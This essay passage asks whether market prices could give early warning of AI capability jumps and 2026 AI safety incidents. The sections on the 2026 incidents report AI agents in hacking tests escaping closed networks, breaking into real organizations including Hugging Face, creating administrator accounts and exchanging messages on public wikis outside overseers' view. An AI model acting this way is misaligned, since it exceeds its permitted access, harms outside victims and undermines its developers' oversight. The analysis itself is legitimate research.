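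Suppose an employee is 90% sure that an unreleased model would top the leaderboard, but thinks there is only a 50% chance of a release before the deadline. A contract that pays $1 if the model tops the leaderboard by the deadline is worth $0.45 to the employee. If it already trades at $0.40, the employee's buying will raise the price by at most five cents, which nobody would notice. Once the company has set a release date before the deadline and has a 95% chance of meeting it, the contract is worth about $0.86. The price can then jump, but the launch may be only days away. Outsiders would learn that a release was coming, and perhaps that the model was good, but not what new things it could do, unless someone had already written a contract on that exact ability.

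Safety failures fit the pattern less well. Before a failure, insiders can know only that the risk is raised, as with Challenger. Afterwards, the company has to decide whether and when to tell the public. From then on, the failure resembles a product launch, with a date and a draft announcement that lawyers and press officers have read.

Suppose an AI system breaks out of a test on 1 March. On 20 March the company decides to publish a report on 27 March, and on 25 March people who have seen the draft bet that the company will disclose an incident by the end of the month. If the price jumps that day, it gives two days' notice of the report but comes 24 days after the failure. Anyone whose systems the AI had reached would have needed the warning on 1 March. The delay would shrink if staff bet as soon as they learned of the failure, but they could not know then whether the company would disclose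 it. Fewer people would also know about the failure, because a company would be unlikely to put such a report in a tool open to every employee.

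## Capability jumps in share, bond and cryptocurrency prices

A contract on a launch date pays whoever gets the date right, but a share price moves only if investors think a new AI system will change a company's profits, so they have to understand the result as well as hear about it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published nearly everything investors needed, but shares in the chipmaker Nvidia did not fall until a week later.

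### DeepSeek-R1, day by day

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released the language model V3. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excluded research and earlier runs but was still strikingly low. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before answering. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and anyone could download it and read the paper. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

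If such good AI needed so little computing, companies might buy fewer chips. Nvidia's closing prices in the days that followed were:

| Date in January 2025 | What happened | Nvidia's close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (Friday) | | $137.71 | |
| 20 (Monday) | DeepSeek releases R1 on a US market holiday | | |
| 21 | OpenAI and partners announce up to $500 billion for data centers | $140.83 | +2.3% |
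| 22 | | $147.07 | +4.4% |
| 23 | | $147.22 | +0.1% |
| 24 (Friday) | Well-known investors praise R1 on social media | $142.62 | −3.1% |
| 27 (Monday) | DeepSeek's app tops Apple's US download chart | $118.42 | −17.0% |
| 28 | | $128.99 | +8.9% |

The fall on 27 January cost Nvidia's shareholders about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The price had risen for three trading days after the release, partly because of the data center announcement. It then fell about 3% on the Friday before the crash, which could have been an early sign, but daily moves of that size were common in that period.

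Over the weekend, investors learned that millions of people were downloading the app and that other investors were worried, but no important technical fact came out. Other investors' worry is a good reason to sell, even for someone who thinks it is mistaken. Some investors may also have read the paper on 20 January and concluded, reasonably, that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. Nvidia was back at about $140 by 20 February, so perhaps the price on 27 January was wrong and the earlier one was right. Either way, readers of DeepSeek's paper learned of the capability a week before anyone could have learned of it from Nvidia's share price.

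DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and some investors asked whether the fund had bet against Nvidia in advance. Nobody has shown that it did, and such a bet would have been losing money for most of the first week.

### Software and security shares in 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for its office assistant Claude Cowork, including one for legal work such as reviewing contracts. Shares in companies that sell legal information fell the following Tuesday, two trading days later. Thomson Reuters lost about 16%, RELX about 14% and Wolters Kluwer about 13%.

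The leak of Claude Mythos moved prices faster. On 26 March *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left draft announcements in a publicly searchable data store. The drafts described an unreleased model with much stronger hacking skills than any other, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing one. On 27 March shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large cybersecurity companies, each fell about 6%. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April.

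| Case | First public report | Main share move | Official announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | fifth trading day after | same day as the report |
| Cowork plug-ins | 30 January 2026 | second trading day after | same day as the report |
| Claude Mythos | 26 March 2026 | next trading day | 12 days after the report |

Security shares moved 11 days before the official announcement but had no lead over the first public report, because investors were reacting to that report. Prices reacted faster to the leak than to the other two events, probably because *Fortune* had already explained what the model could do and which industry it threatened.

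### What laboratory staff could trade

Anthropic had opened an early version of Mythos to internal use on 24 February, a month before the leak. The researchers who train a model and see its test scores are the first to learn of a capability jump. Employees who use the model learn next, followed by outside testers, cloud providers and companies with early access. Press officers and lawyers learn of it as the release approaches. By the last weeks before release, many people outside the laboratory may know.

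Anthropic was a private company at the time, so none of these people could buy its shares on an exchange. They could have traded shares in a listed partner, but a laboratory's success has a smaller effect on a partner's value. Suppose a laboratory is worth $400 billion and a partner worth $2 trillion owns 15% of it. If a capability jump makes the laboratory worth 25% more, the partner gains $15 billion, or 0.75% of its value. Shares in large technology companies commonly move by more than that in a day.

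Share prices move more at companies that the new model might hurt, as the 6% falls in March show, but an insider would have had to guess the direction. Better hacking tools might replace security companies' products or increase demand for them, and on 7 April Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in its plan to use Mythos for defense. An insider who knew of those partnerships in March might have bought the shares just before other investors sold them.

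Trading in another company's shares can also be insider trading. In 2024 a California jury found a former drug company executive liable because he bought options on a competitor after learning that his own employer was about to be taken over.

On 20 February, four days before Mythos went into internal use, Anthropic announced a tool that searches computer code for security flaws, and CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 8%. An outsider could not have told whether further selling of security shares over the next month came from insiders or from investors still reacting to that news.

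### Bitcoin and the secret cryptography results

Insiders who learn that a model can break encryption can trade bitcoin, whose value depends directly on its cryptography being secure. Bitcoin's owners authorize payments with digital signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics, which also helps protect much of the internet. Anyone who could calculate a private key from the matching public key could spend the owner's coins.

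Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are withholding the exact dates.

So the secret had existed for some time, and more people were learning it. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirming that "we were briefed on something". Torpey also describes a press report that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using the company's AI on the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Employees who know nothing of the findings can guess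 from such an order that something has happened, as Ying did at Equifax.

Rumors spread on the social network X from October, well before the official warning, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were withholding results that would break systems in use. The first public report is best dated to that post, because he was the first prominent person to vouch for the rumor under his own name. Two days later he wrote that the one breakthrough he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to deployed systems.

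The table sets bitcoin's price beside the news, in US Eastern Time:

| Date in 2026 | What was public | Price of bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October | Anonymous rumors | $77,589 |
| 21 November | Anonymous rumors | low of $55,501 |
| 23–29 November | Aaronson's posts, then reports in *Nature* and *The Guardian* | high of about $64,700 |
| 30 November | A German agency is examining a claim that someone has broken RSA | about $59,300 |
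| 2 December, evening | US agencies warn of AI discoveries, and Prince calls the matter urgent | about $59,300 |
| 3 December, morning | The same | low of $50,926 |
| 4 December, morning | Britain has confirmed a discovery | $50,330 |
| 5 December, morning | An unsupported rumor about OpenAI | low of $40,810 |
| 5 December, around midday | The laboratories' joint statement | about $43,300, then nearly $44,700, then back down |

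*Why Is Bitcoin Dropping?* (Belov, 2026) gives the November prices, and *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives the low on 3 December.

Bitcoin's price moves before the warning do not stand out from noise. If bitcoin typically moves by 3% in a day, it moves by about 8% in a week. It fell 8% from its high in the last week of November to the evening of 2 December, and measuring from the week's highest price overstates the fall. The price hardly changed between 30 November and the evening of 2 December, although the rumor had reached national newspapers and a government agency.

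Bitcoin's earlier fall, of about a third between 4 and 21 November, was much larger than its typical move of about 12% over that many days. Public events could explain it without insider selling, although people inside the laboratories probably already knew of the weaknesses. Belov reports that investors withdrew $5.78 billion from US bitcoin funds between 1 and 27 November. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, dates the downward trend to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October. High interest rates and the appeal of AI shares had also been drawing money away from bitcoin for months.

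A better test would compare bitcoin with tokens that claim protection against code-breaking. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) reports that when the news came, two such tokens, Zcash and the smaller Quantus, rose by around 30% and nearly 40% over 24 hours, while bitcoin fell another 6%. If insiders had been selling bitcoin in November because of the mathematics, a similar but smaller gap might have opened then. The withdrawals from bitcoin funds are what one would expect if investors were simply losing interest.

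Options gave no clearer sign of informed trading. *Bitcoin Options* (Jones, 2026) reports that in mid-November the largest position on Deribit, the main exchange for bitcoin options, was in puts at $60,000, with $900 million outstanding. An insider could have added a million dollars to it without anyone noticing. On 20 November puts made up 55% of the day's trading but only 45% of outstanding contracts, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Options Open Interest Falls 9.59% to $29.70 Billion* (2026).

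On 27 November, two days after Aaronson's first post, Cedar News' *Bitcoin's crash fears fade ahead of $7.5 billion options expiry* (2026) reported that traders were paying less for immediate protection against a fall. Puts expiring in December still carried a premium. That premium is the closest thing to a warning in the record, but it could also reflect the previous month's heavy losses and the US jobs report and Federal Reserve meeting due in early December.

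After the agencies and Prince spoke on 2 December, bitcoin fell by 14% in about half a day, almost five times a typical daily move. This was a week after Aaronson's first post and within hours of the official warning. Some investors explained the fall differently, and Hindustan Times' *Bitcoin price falls below $60,000 as AI stock sell-off hits crypto* (2026) attributed it to a drop in AI shares that morning. Forced sales also deepened the fall, as exchanges closed more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money.

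The next fall followed a rumor. On the afternoon of 4 December, a post on X citing unnamed sources claimed that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. An OpenAI scientist denied it, but by the next morning bitcoin was about 20% lower than a day earlier, according to VPNLab.io's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on fears that AI will break its cryptography* (2026). This was a larger fall than the one that followed a warning from three government agencies, although by then many holders were selling simply because the price was falling.

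The joint statement lifted the price by about 3%, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the gain had gone by mid-afternoon. The statement did not settle whether elliptic curves were affected. By then, options traders were very worried. An unverified snapshot in EconoTimes' *Deribit Christmas Bitcoin Options Show a 32-Point Downside Volatility Premium* (2026) put the implied volatility of puts expiring on 25 December at 118%, compared with 86% for similar calls. Implied volatility is the size of the price swings reflected in an option's price, and 118% a year corresponds to about 6% a day.

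Public documents were more informative than any of these prices. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the National Security Agency's advisory on 2 December and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, the size bitcoin uses, were probably much weaker than people had thought. A critic replied that the agency had dropped one such curve from its own list years earlier. Readers had also known since the spring that the threat was growing, because Google had announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the same 256-bit curves with fewer resources. Aaronson described it in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*.

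Bitcoin transfers are another possible signal because anyone can see them on the blockchain. An owner who feared an attack on elliptic curves could move coins to an address that keeps its public key hidden. Torpey reports that four accounts untouched since about 2010 each moved 50 bitcoin in this way around the time of the crash. Those transfers came too late to be a warning, but a wave of similar ones before any news would be a more specific signal than a falling price.

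### Interest rates and expected growth

Share and bitcoin prices respond to particular results. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, looks for a broader signal in interest rates. It argues that real rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to transform the economy or to destroy humanity.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more. The standard formula is

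$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ measures impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. A chance of extinction works like extra impatience and adds to $\rho$.

Chow and his co-authors compared countries, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, and found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates. In a January 2023 essay, written when US 30-year real rates were about 1.5%, they had concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

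That conclusion is safest against the view that investors were confident of transformative AI. The formula uses a single growth rate, but investors weigh several possible futures. Suppose there is some chance that growth jumps to 30% a year in ten years' time and stays there for the next twenty. Applying the same reasoning to each future and averaging the value of a dollar repaid after 30 years gives these rates:

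| Chance of the growth explosion | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance that AI makes people vastly richer within 30 years adds only about a third of a percentage point to a bond's interest rate, because a dollar repaid in that world is worth almost nothing and the bond's value depends on the other 90%. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add the same amount, so a rise in the rate doesn't show which outcome investors expect. A third of a point is also easy to miss when government borrowing and central banks move rates too.

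One laboratory's secret would be even harder to detect. If insiders' trading raised the perceived chance from 10% to 12%, the 30-year rate would rise by 0.075 percentage points, about as much as it moves in an ordinary day or two.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how US bond yields changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the formula, investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. They may have expected more from the new models than the releases delivered.

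The two studies are compatible, because one is about the level of rates and the other is about changes at particular moments. But Andrews and Farboodi's result counts against using rising yields as an alarm, since yields fell when new models came out. That result rests on releases from only two years, and other news broke in the same weeks. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into government bonds.

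Both studies also treat the economy as if one typical person did all the saving. If AI made the owners of companies rich and cost many other people their jobs, worried workers might save more, and wealthy owners would probably save much of their gains. Interest rates could then stay low during a boom. An investor convinced that extinction is near also gains little from betting on higher rates, because they may not live to spend the profit.

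## The AI incidents of 2026

Anthropic's staff knew about Mythos at least a month before the public did. But in most of the year's incidents, an AI system broke into somebody else's computers weeks or months before anyone at its developer noticed.

Most of these incidents began as tests of hacking ability. Testers gave a model an invented target on a network that was supposed to be closed, but the model reached the internet and entered the systems of real organizations. In the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in one at OpenAI, a test network built by the company Irregular was mistakenly connected to the internet. In OpenAI's best-known case, the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

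| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned | Time known only to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | 9 September | 9 to 39 days |
| Three other Claude models enter three organizations' systems | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | late July | 18 September | about seven weeks |
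| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 1 to 2 days for OpenAI's role |
| Agents in a UK government test target real people and organizations | 25–28 July | by 4 August | 4 August | 10 days at most |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a company | before August | probably late July | 5 August | probably 5 to 9 days |

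The dates for the three Claude cases come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the Hugging Face dates come from an OpenAI technical report. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it told all the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about the Claude cases on 27 July, so Google and Meta probably heard in the last days of that month. A letter to Meta from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August.

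### Accidents that nobody had noticed

Traders cannot act on an accident until someone notices it. Anthropic began looking for break-ins on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its own. It searched 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

That search missed the January case because it left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the case in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company did not know about the January incident for at least six months, so during that time its employees had no inside information about it to sell.

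Some evidence was public for about four months before anyone recognized it. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of these incidents, describes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages on little-visited public wikis during training. The first test edits date from 11 May, and outside researchers published their discovery in September. The same researchers then reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, in May. A market would have helped only if a trader had found the wiki messages before the researchers did.

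### Warnings that OpenAI's staff misread

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the Hugging Face problem for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff traced a 27 June security alert to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to an administrator account that the agents had created. OpenAI took the affected software offline, told its maker about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incidents had not yet understood what the agents' messages to one another meant.

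An employee who did understand it in early July would have been much like the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, knowing that the risk was higher but not that an accident would happen. That knowledge would have justified only a small rise in the price of a contract on a break-in.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI's next alert came three days later, and its staff did not connect the two events until 20 July. By then the only fact not yet public was whose agents had done it, and OpenAI published that the next day.

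### Who knew, and for how long

None of the companies has published how many people knew about an incident before the public did, so any number is a guess. OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the research model that did most of the damage, but its response to the incident involved teams from across the company, executives, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Perhaps a hundred people or more could have known for about a day.

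Probably several dozen people knew about the incidents: Anthropic's reviewers, managers and lawyers for up to six days, and Irregular and two of the victims for three. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model behave as intended. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had been too confident about what the models believed, so an insider trading in July would have known the milder version.

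Google's break-ins stayed secret the longest. Its security team, Irregular and the three companies that Google contacted knew about them for about seven weeks. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Willison quotes, Google thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google confirmed the incidents when the newspaper asked about them.

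Seven weeks is ample time to trade, but the price of a contract on whether Google would disclose the break-ins might have fallen even though they had happened, as with the invented theft of model weights, because employees who knew that Google planned no announcement would have bought No. A contract that paid out on the break-ins themselves, whoever reported them, would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to report them.

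Outsiders could guess without a leak that another company would disclose an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted incidents by 5 August, and Google was an obvious candidate to be next. On 6 August Willison joked that Gemini needed to catch up, six weeks before Google confirmed that it had already had an incident. A market price on another disclosure would probably have risen in August for the same reason, so a high price would not have been evidence of insider trading.

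The press had better sources than traders in any market did. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported the Meta case, citing people familiar with it, and Meta confirmed it. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before. People who knew about the incident had evidently chosen to tell a reporter, which also informs the public faster than a small bet does.

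### JFrog's share price

One listed company, JFrog, had a direct stake in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stores and delivers software packages. OpenAI told JFrog about a first flaw on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion and 15 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | JFrog's shares |
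|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI privately reports a flaw to JFrog | |
| 7 | | 12-month high of $99.22 |
| 9 | | close at $95.50 |
| 10 | | close at $89.69, down 6.1% |
| 20 | | close at $90.43 |
| 21 | Morgan Stanley downgrades the shares, and OpenAI discloses the incident without naming JFrog | close at $85.46, down 5.5% |
| 22 | An analyst's suggestion that the vendor may be JFrog is public | close at $79.68 |
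| 28 | OpenAI names Artifactory | |

JFrog's shares peaked the day after OpenAI's private report and were 9% lower by 20 July. This is weak evidence of a leak. The shares had more than doubled since March and often moved by 5% or more in a day. If a typical daily move is 4%, a typical move over those nine trading days is 12%. Measuring from the year's highest price also exaggerates the fall.

Trading volume doesn't support the idea either. Weiss Ratings' *JFrog Ltd. (FROG) Down 6.1%* (2026) reports that 611,006 shares traded on 10 July. Weiss Ratings' *JFrog Ltd. (FROG) Down 5.5%* (2026) reports 1.36 million on 21 July and a 90-day average of about 2.9 million. Ahern found that insiders who can choose their day prefer busy ones. There was also a public reason to sell on 21 July, because Morgan Stanley's analyst thought the price had risen too far.

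JFrog's staff may not have known much on 6 July. Software companies regularly receive private reports of flaws, and staff would not necessarily have inferred from a large customer's report that its AI agents had been using the flaw to escape. Put options might show more than the share price, as Mitts and Talley found for data breaches, but none of these accounts covers them.

The clearest fall in share price came after the disclosure. *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day* (Asuncion, 2026) puts JFrog's fall on 22 July at 7.95%, although the previous day's close given by Weiss Ratings implies 6.8%. OpenAI had described the product without naming it. Mark Cash, an analyst at Raymond James, reasoned that it sounded like JFrog's Artifactory and that JFrog had AI laboratories among its customers. Asuncion warned that anyone trading on this was trading on a guess. Fortune reported on 29 July that OpenAI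 had since named the product as Artifactory, confirming the guess.

Investors identified the vendor six days before OpenAI confirmed it, much as they had singled out Thiokol before the official inquiry did. They relied on a published description that a careful reader could have used just as well, and the price gave no warning of the incident itself.

### Shares, private companies and event contracts

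Of the laboratory owners in the table, only Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had listed shares. The company reports, Willison's log and the press accounts of these incidents describe no unusual trading in either company's shares before the news. None of these sources includes an analysis of trading records, so unusual trading may still have occurred.

Such a trade offered little profit. Even if news of the three break-ins had cost Alphabet $2 billion, its $4 trillion market value would have fallen by 0.05%, far less than the share price moves on an ordinary day.

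OpenAI and Anthropic were private, but traders could still bet on their value. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract on Ventuals that tracks Anthropic's valuation until the company lists its shares. When the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the contract's implied valuation fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then was back at $550 billion a day or two later. On Polymarket, the odds of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

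That dispute threatened the company's government business and was front-page news, yet most of its effect on prices disappeared within days. A break-in by a test model would matter less to Anthropic's value, so the effect of early selling by insiders would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

Some event contracts had too little trading for their prices to be informative. Orrery's *The market moved* shows a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would list its shares in October, priced at $0.62 after only $117 of trading. No account of the incidents mentions a contract on an AI system breaking out of a test. The closest was a contract on whether a laboratory would stop training.

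### A 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training

On Saturday 10 October, at 11:31 a.m. Eastern Time, Polymarket posted on X: "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduced the post and described the probability as too high for investors in chips and data centers to ignore. The post gives the only published price and doesn't define a pause or show earlier price movements, so any judgment about the contract has to rest on what else was public at the time.

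A good deal was. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work already:

| Pause | When it ran | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks | about a month from April | 31 August |
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | two weeks in August | 18 August |
| Anthropic stops its riskier reinforcement learning | several weeks, mostly in August | 31 August |
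| OpenAI stops training and testing its strongest models | 20 September to 1 October | November at the latest |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model | November to January | 30 November |

OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). Its September pause followed a research model gaining limited internet access, as the company explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic announced its own August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) reported it the same evening in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, and two days later Nolan (2026) compared it with OpenAI's in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following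 rogue agent hacks*.

The most recent news was a blog post Anthropic had published the day before, on Friday 9 October, about further unintended activity by its agents. The *New York Times*, quoted by Willison, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. A trader who had read the post and remembered what both companies did after their earlier incidents could reasonably have put the chance of another pause at 40% from public information alone.

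The phrase "pauses AI training" could also mean anything from stopping a few risky tasks to stopping everything. On 31 August Anthropic said most reinforcement learning had resumed but some high-risk tasks remained paused. If a partial pause counted, and some tasks were still paused in October, the contract's condition might already have been met when trading opened. Traders who paid only $0.40 must have expected a stricter rule or been unsure which rule applied.

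Anthropic's next known pause came on 30 November, a month after the deadline, so the contract probably resolved to No. An alarm set at $0.25 would have gone off falsely at this price, but one set at $0.50 would not have.

Treating the price as an early warning, 51 days ahead of the November announcement, gives the market too much credit. The case for doing so is that a 40% chance over the remaining 21 days of October is about 2.4% a day, which would have come to 71% by 30 November if it had continued. But *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) reports the company as saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller internal research would continue. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in releasing models to the public, which is a different decision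 from stopping training.

Inside knowledge might even have favored No. Anthropic had planned to start the main training of its next model in November, so there may have been no main training run to stop in October. An employee who knew that schedule and had heard of no plan to stop other work could have bought No at about $0.60 and collected $1, a gain of 67% in three weeks. Enough of these purchases would have pushed the price of Yes well below $0.40. The price on 10 October looks like a response to public talk, though we can't tell from that price alone whether Yes fell later.

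In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Probably hundreds of employees knew, and the company described both measures on 31 August. This was the best inside information about a pause to trade on, and insiders could have bet on it with confidence for nearly five months, but it had no known market.

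### Reporting deadlines

Laws now require AI companies to report some incidents to governments, and market prices are most useful as a warning if they move before those reports arrive. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

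Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. The law doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused.

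The table applies the three limits to the incidents as if every rule had been in force and covered them. It assumes Google learned of its cases on 27 July, the earliest likely date.

| Company | Knew of its model's role | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | 21 July |
| Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August | 30 July |
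| Google | 27 July | 30 July | 1 August | 11 August | 18 September |

Most of the incidents probably fell outside these rules. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. None of the break-ins is known to have hurt anyone. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, and it is debatable whether the break-ins were serious enough to meet it. Google could therefore have stayed silent for seven weeks without clearly breaking a deadline.

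The legal reporting deadlines also start only when the company knows of an incident. They would not have shortened the six months or more in which Anthropic was unaware of its January case, and neither would a market.

After an incident is discovered, how much a price could add depends on timing. Suppose a contract on Anthropic's incidents had existed and an insider had started buying on 24 July. In Kyle's model, the price would have moved halfway to its true value by 27 July, the day New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired and Anthropic told the victims directly. OpenAI's announcement came a day after its staff had made the connection, which would have left almost no time for a market to work.

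Google's case left the most time for an early warning, because a price move in the first half of August would have come a month before the newspaper's report. The move would also have been public, whereas California keeps incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Other companies that used Irregular's test networks might have acted on a public signal in August, although Irregular had already told the laboratories it considered affected.

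## What a market on AI incidents would need

The public could have learned of Google's break-ins weeks early from a market price, but no known contract covered them. A useful contract would have to be worded so that insiders buy Yes when something has gone wrong, even if the company plans to say nothing. It would also need a sponsor, because few people trade on rare events that are not in the news.

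### A contract on a harmful break-in

Here is an invented contract titled "Will an AI laboratory's system shut down an outside service by 31 January 2027?"

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system built by Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI enters an outside organization's computers without permission and makes a public service of that organization unavailable for at least 24 hours |
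| Circumstances | The developer or its contractor is training, testing or using the system at the time; attacks by customers do not count |
| Deadline | The system enters by 31 January 2027 (other contracts: 31 March and 31 December) |
| Evidence | The developer, the affected organization or a government agency states in writing that the system caused the interruption |
| Time for evidence | The statement appears within 12 months after the deadline |
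| Judges | Three people whom the exchange names in advance and who may not trade |
| Otherwise | The contract pays No |

The 24-hour condition makes the event rare. AI systems broke into outside organizations in each of the first three quarters of 2026, so a contract on any break-in might trade near $1 in an ordinary month. The 2026 cases probably did not meet the 24-hour condition.

Deaths would be a more obvious measure of harm. But the DEATH BETS Act, which the Senate passed on 19 November 2026, would ban federally regulated exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, war or a person's death, including contracts that depend mainly on a death without mentioning one (Grigera Naón 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The House has not yet voted on the bill. If it becomes law, regulated exchanges may be unable to list contracts on the worst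 AI accidents.

The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes four tests for a workable contract. People must be able to check the outcome, the data source must last, no trader should be able to move the result, and enough people must care. The essay warns that nobody can observe what AI "caused", so the judges here check only whether a listed party has said that AI caused the incident. It also warns against relying on one company's voluntary disclosure, so a statement from the victim counts too.

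Disputes over wording can spoil a contract. Kalshi refused to pay traders who had bet that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, because he had been killed and its rule excluded death. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes, according to Fan and colleagues. A voter might also own shares in the contract, so it is safer to have named judges who are barred from trading.

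### If the company says nothing

The deadline applies to when the break-in happens, even if it is announced later. An early Claude model entered outside systems in January 2026, and the public learned of it in September. In such a case, a contract on break-ins by 31 March would have paid No if it also required publication by that date, but Yes if it allowed another year for evidence.

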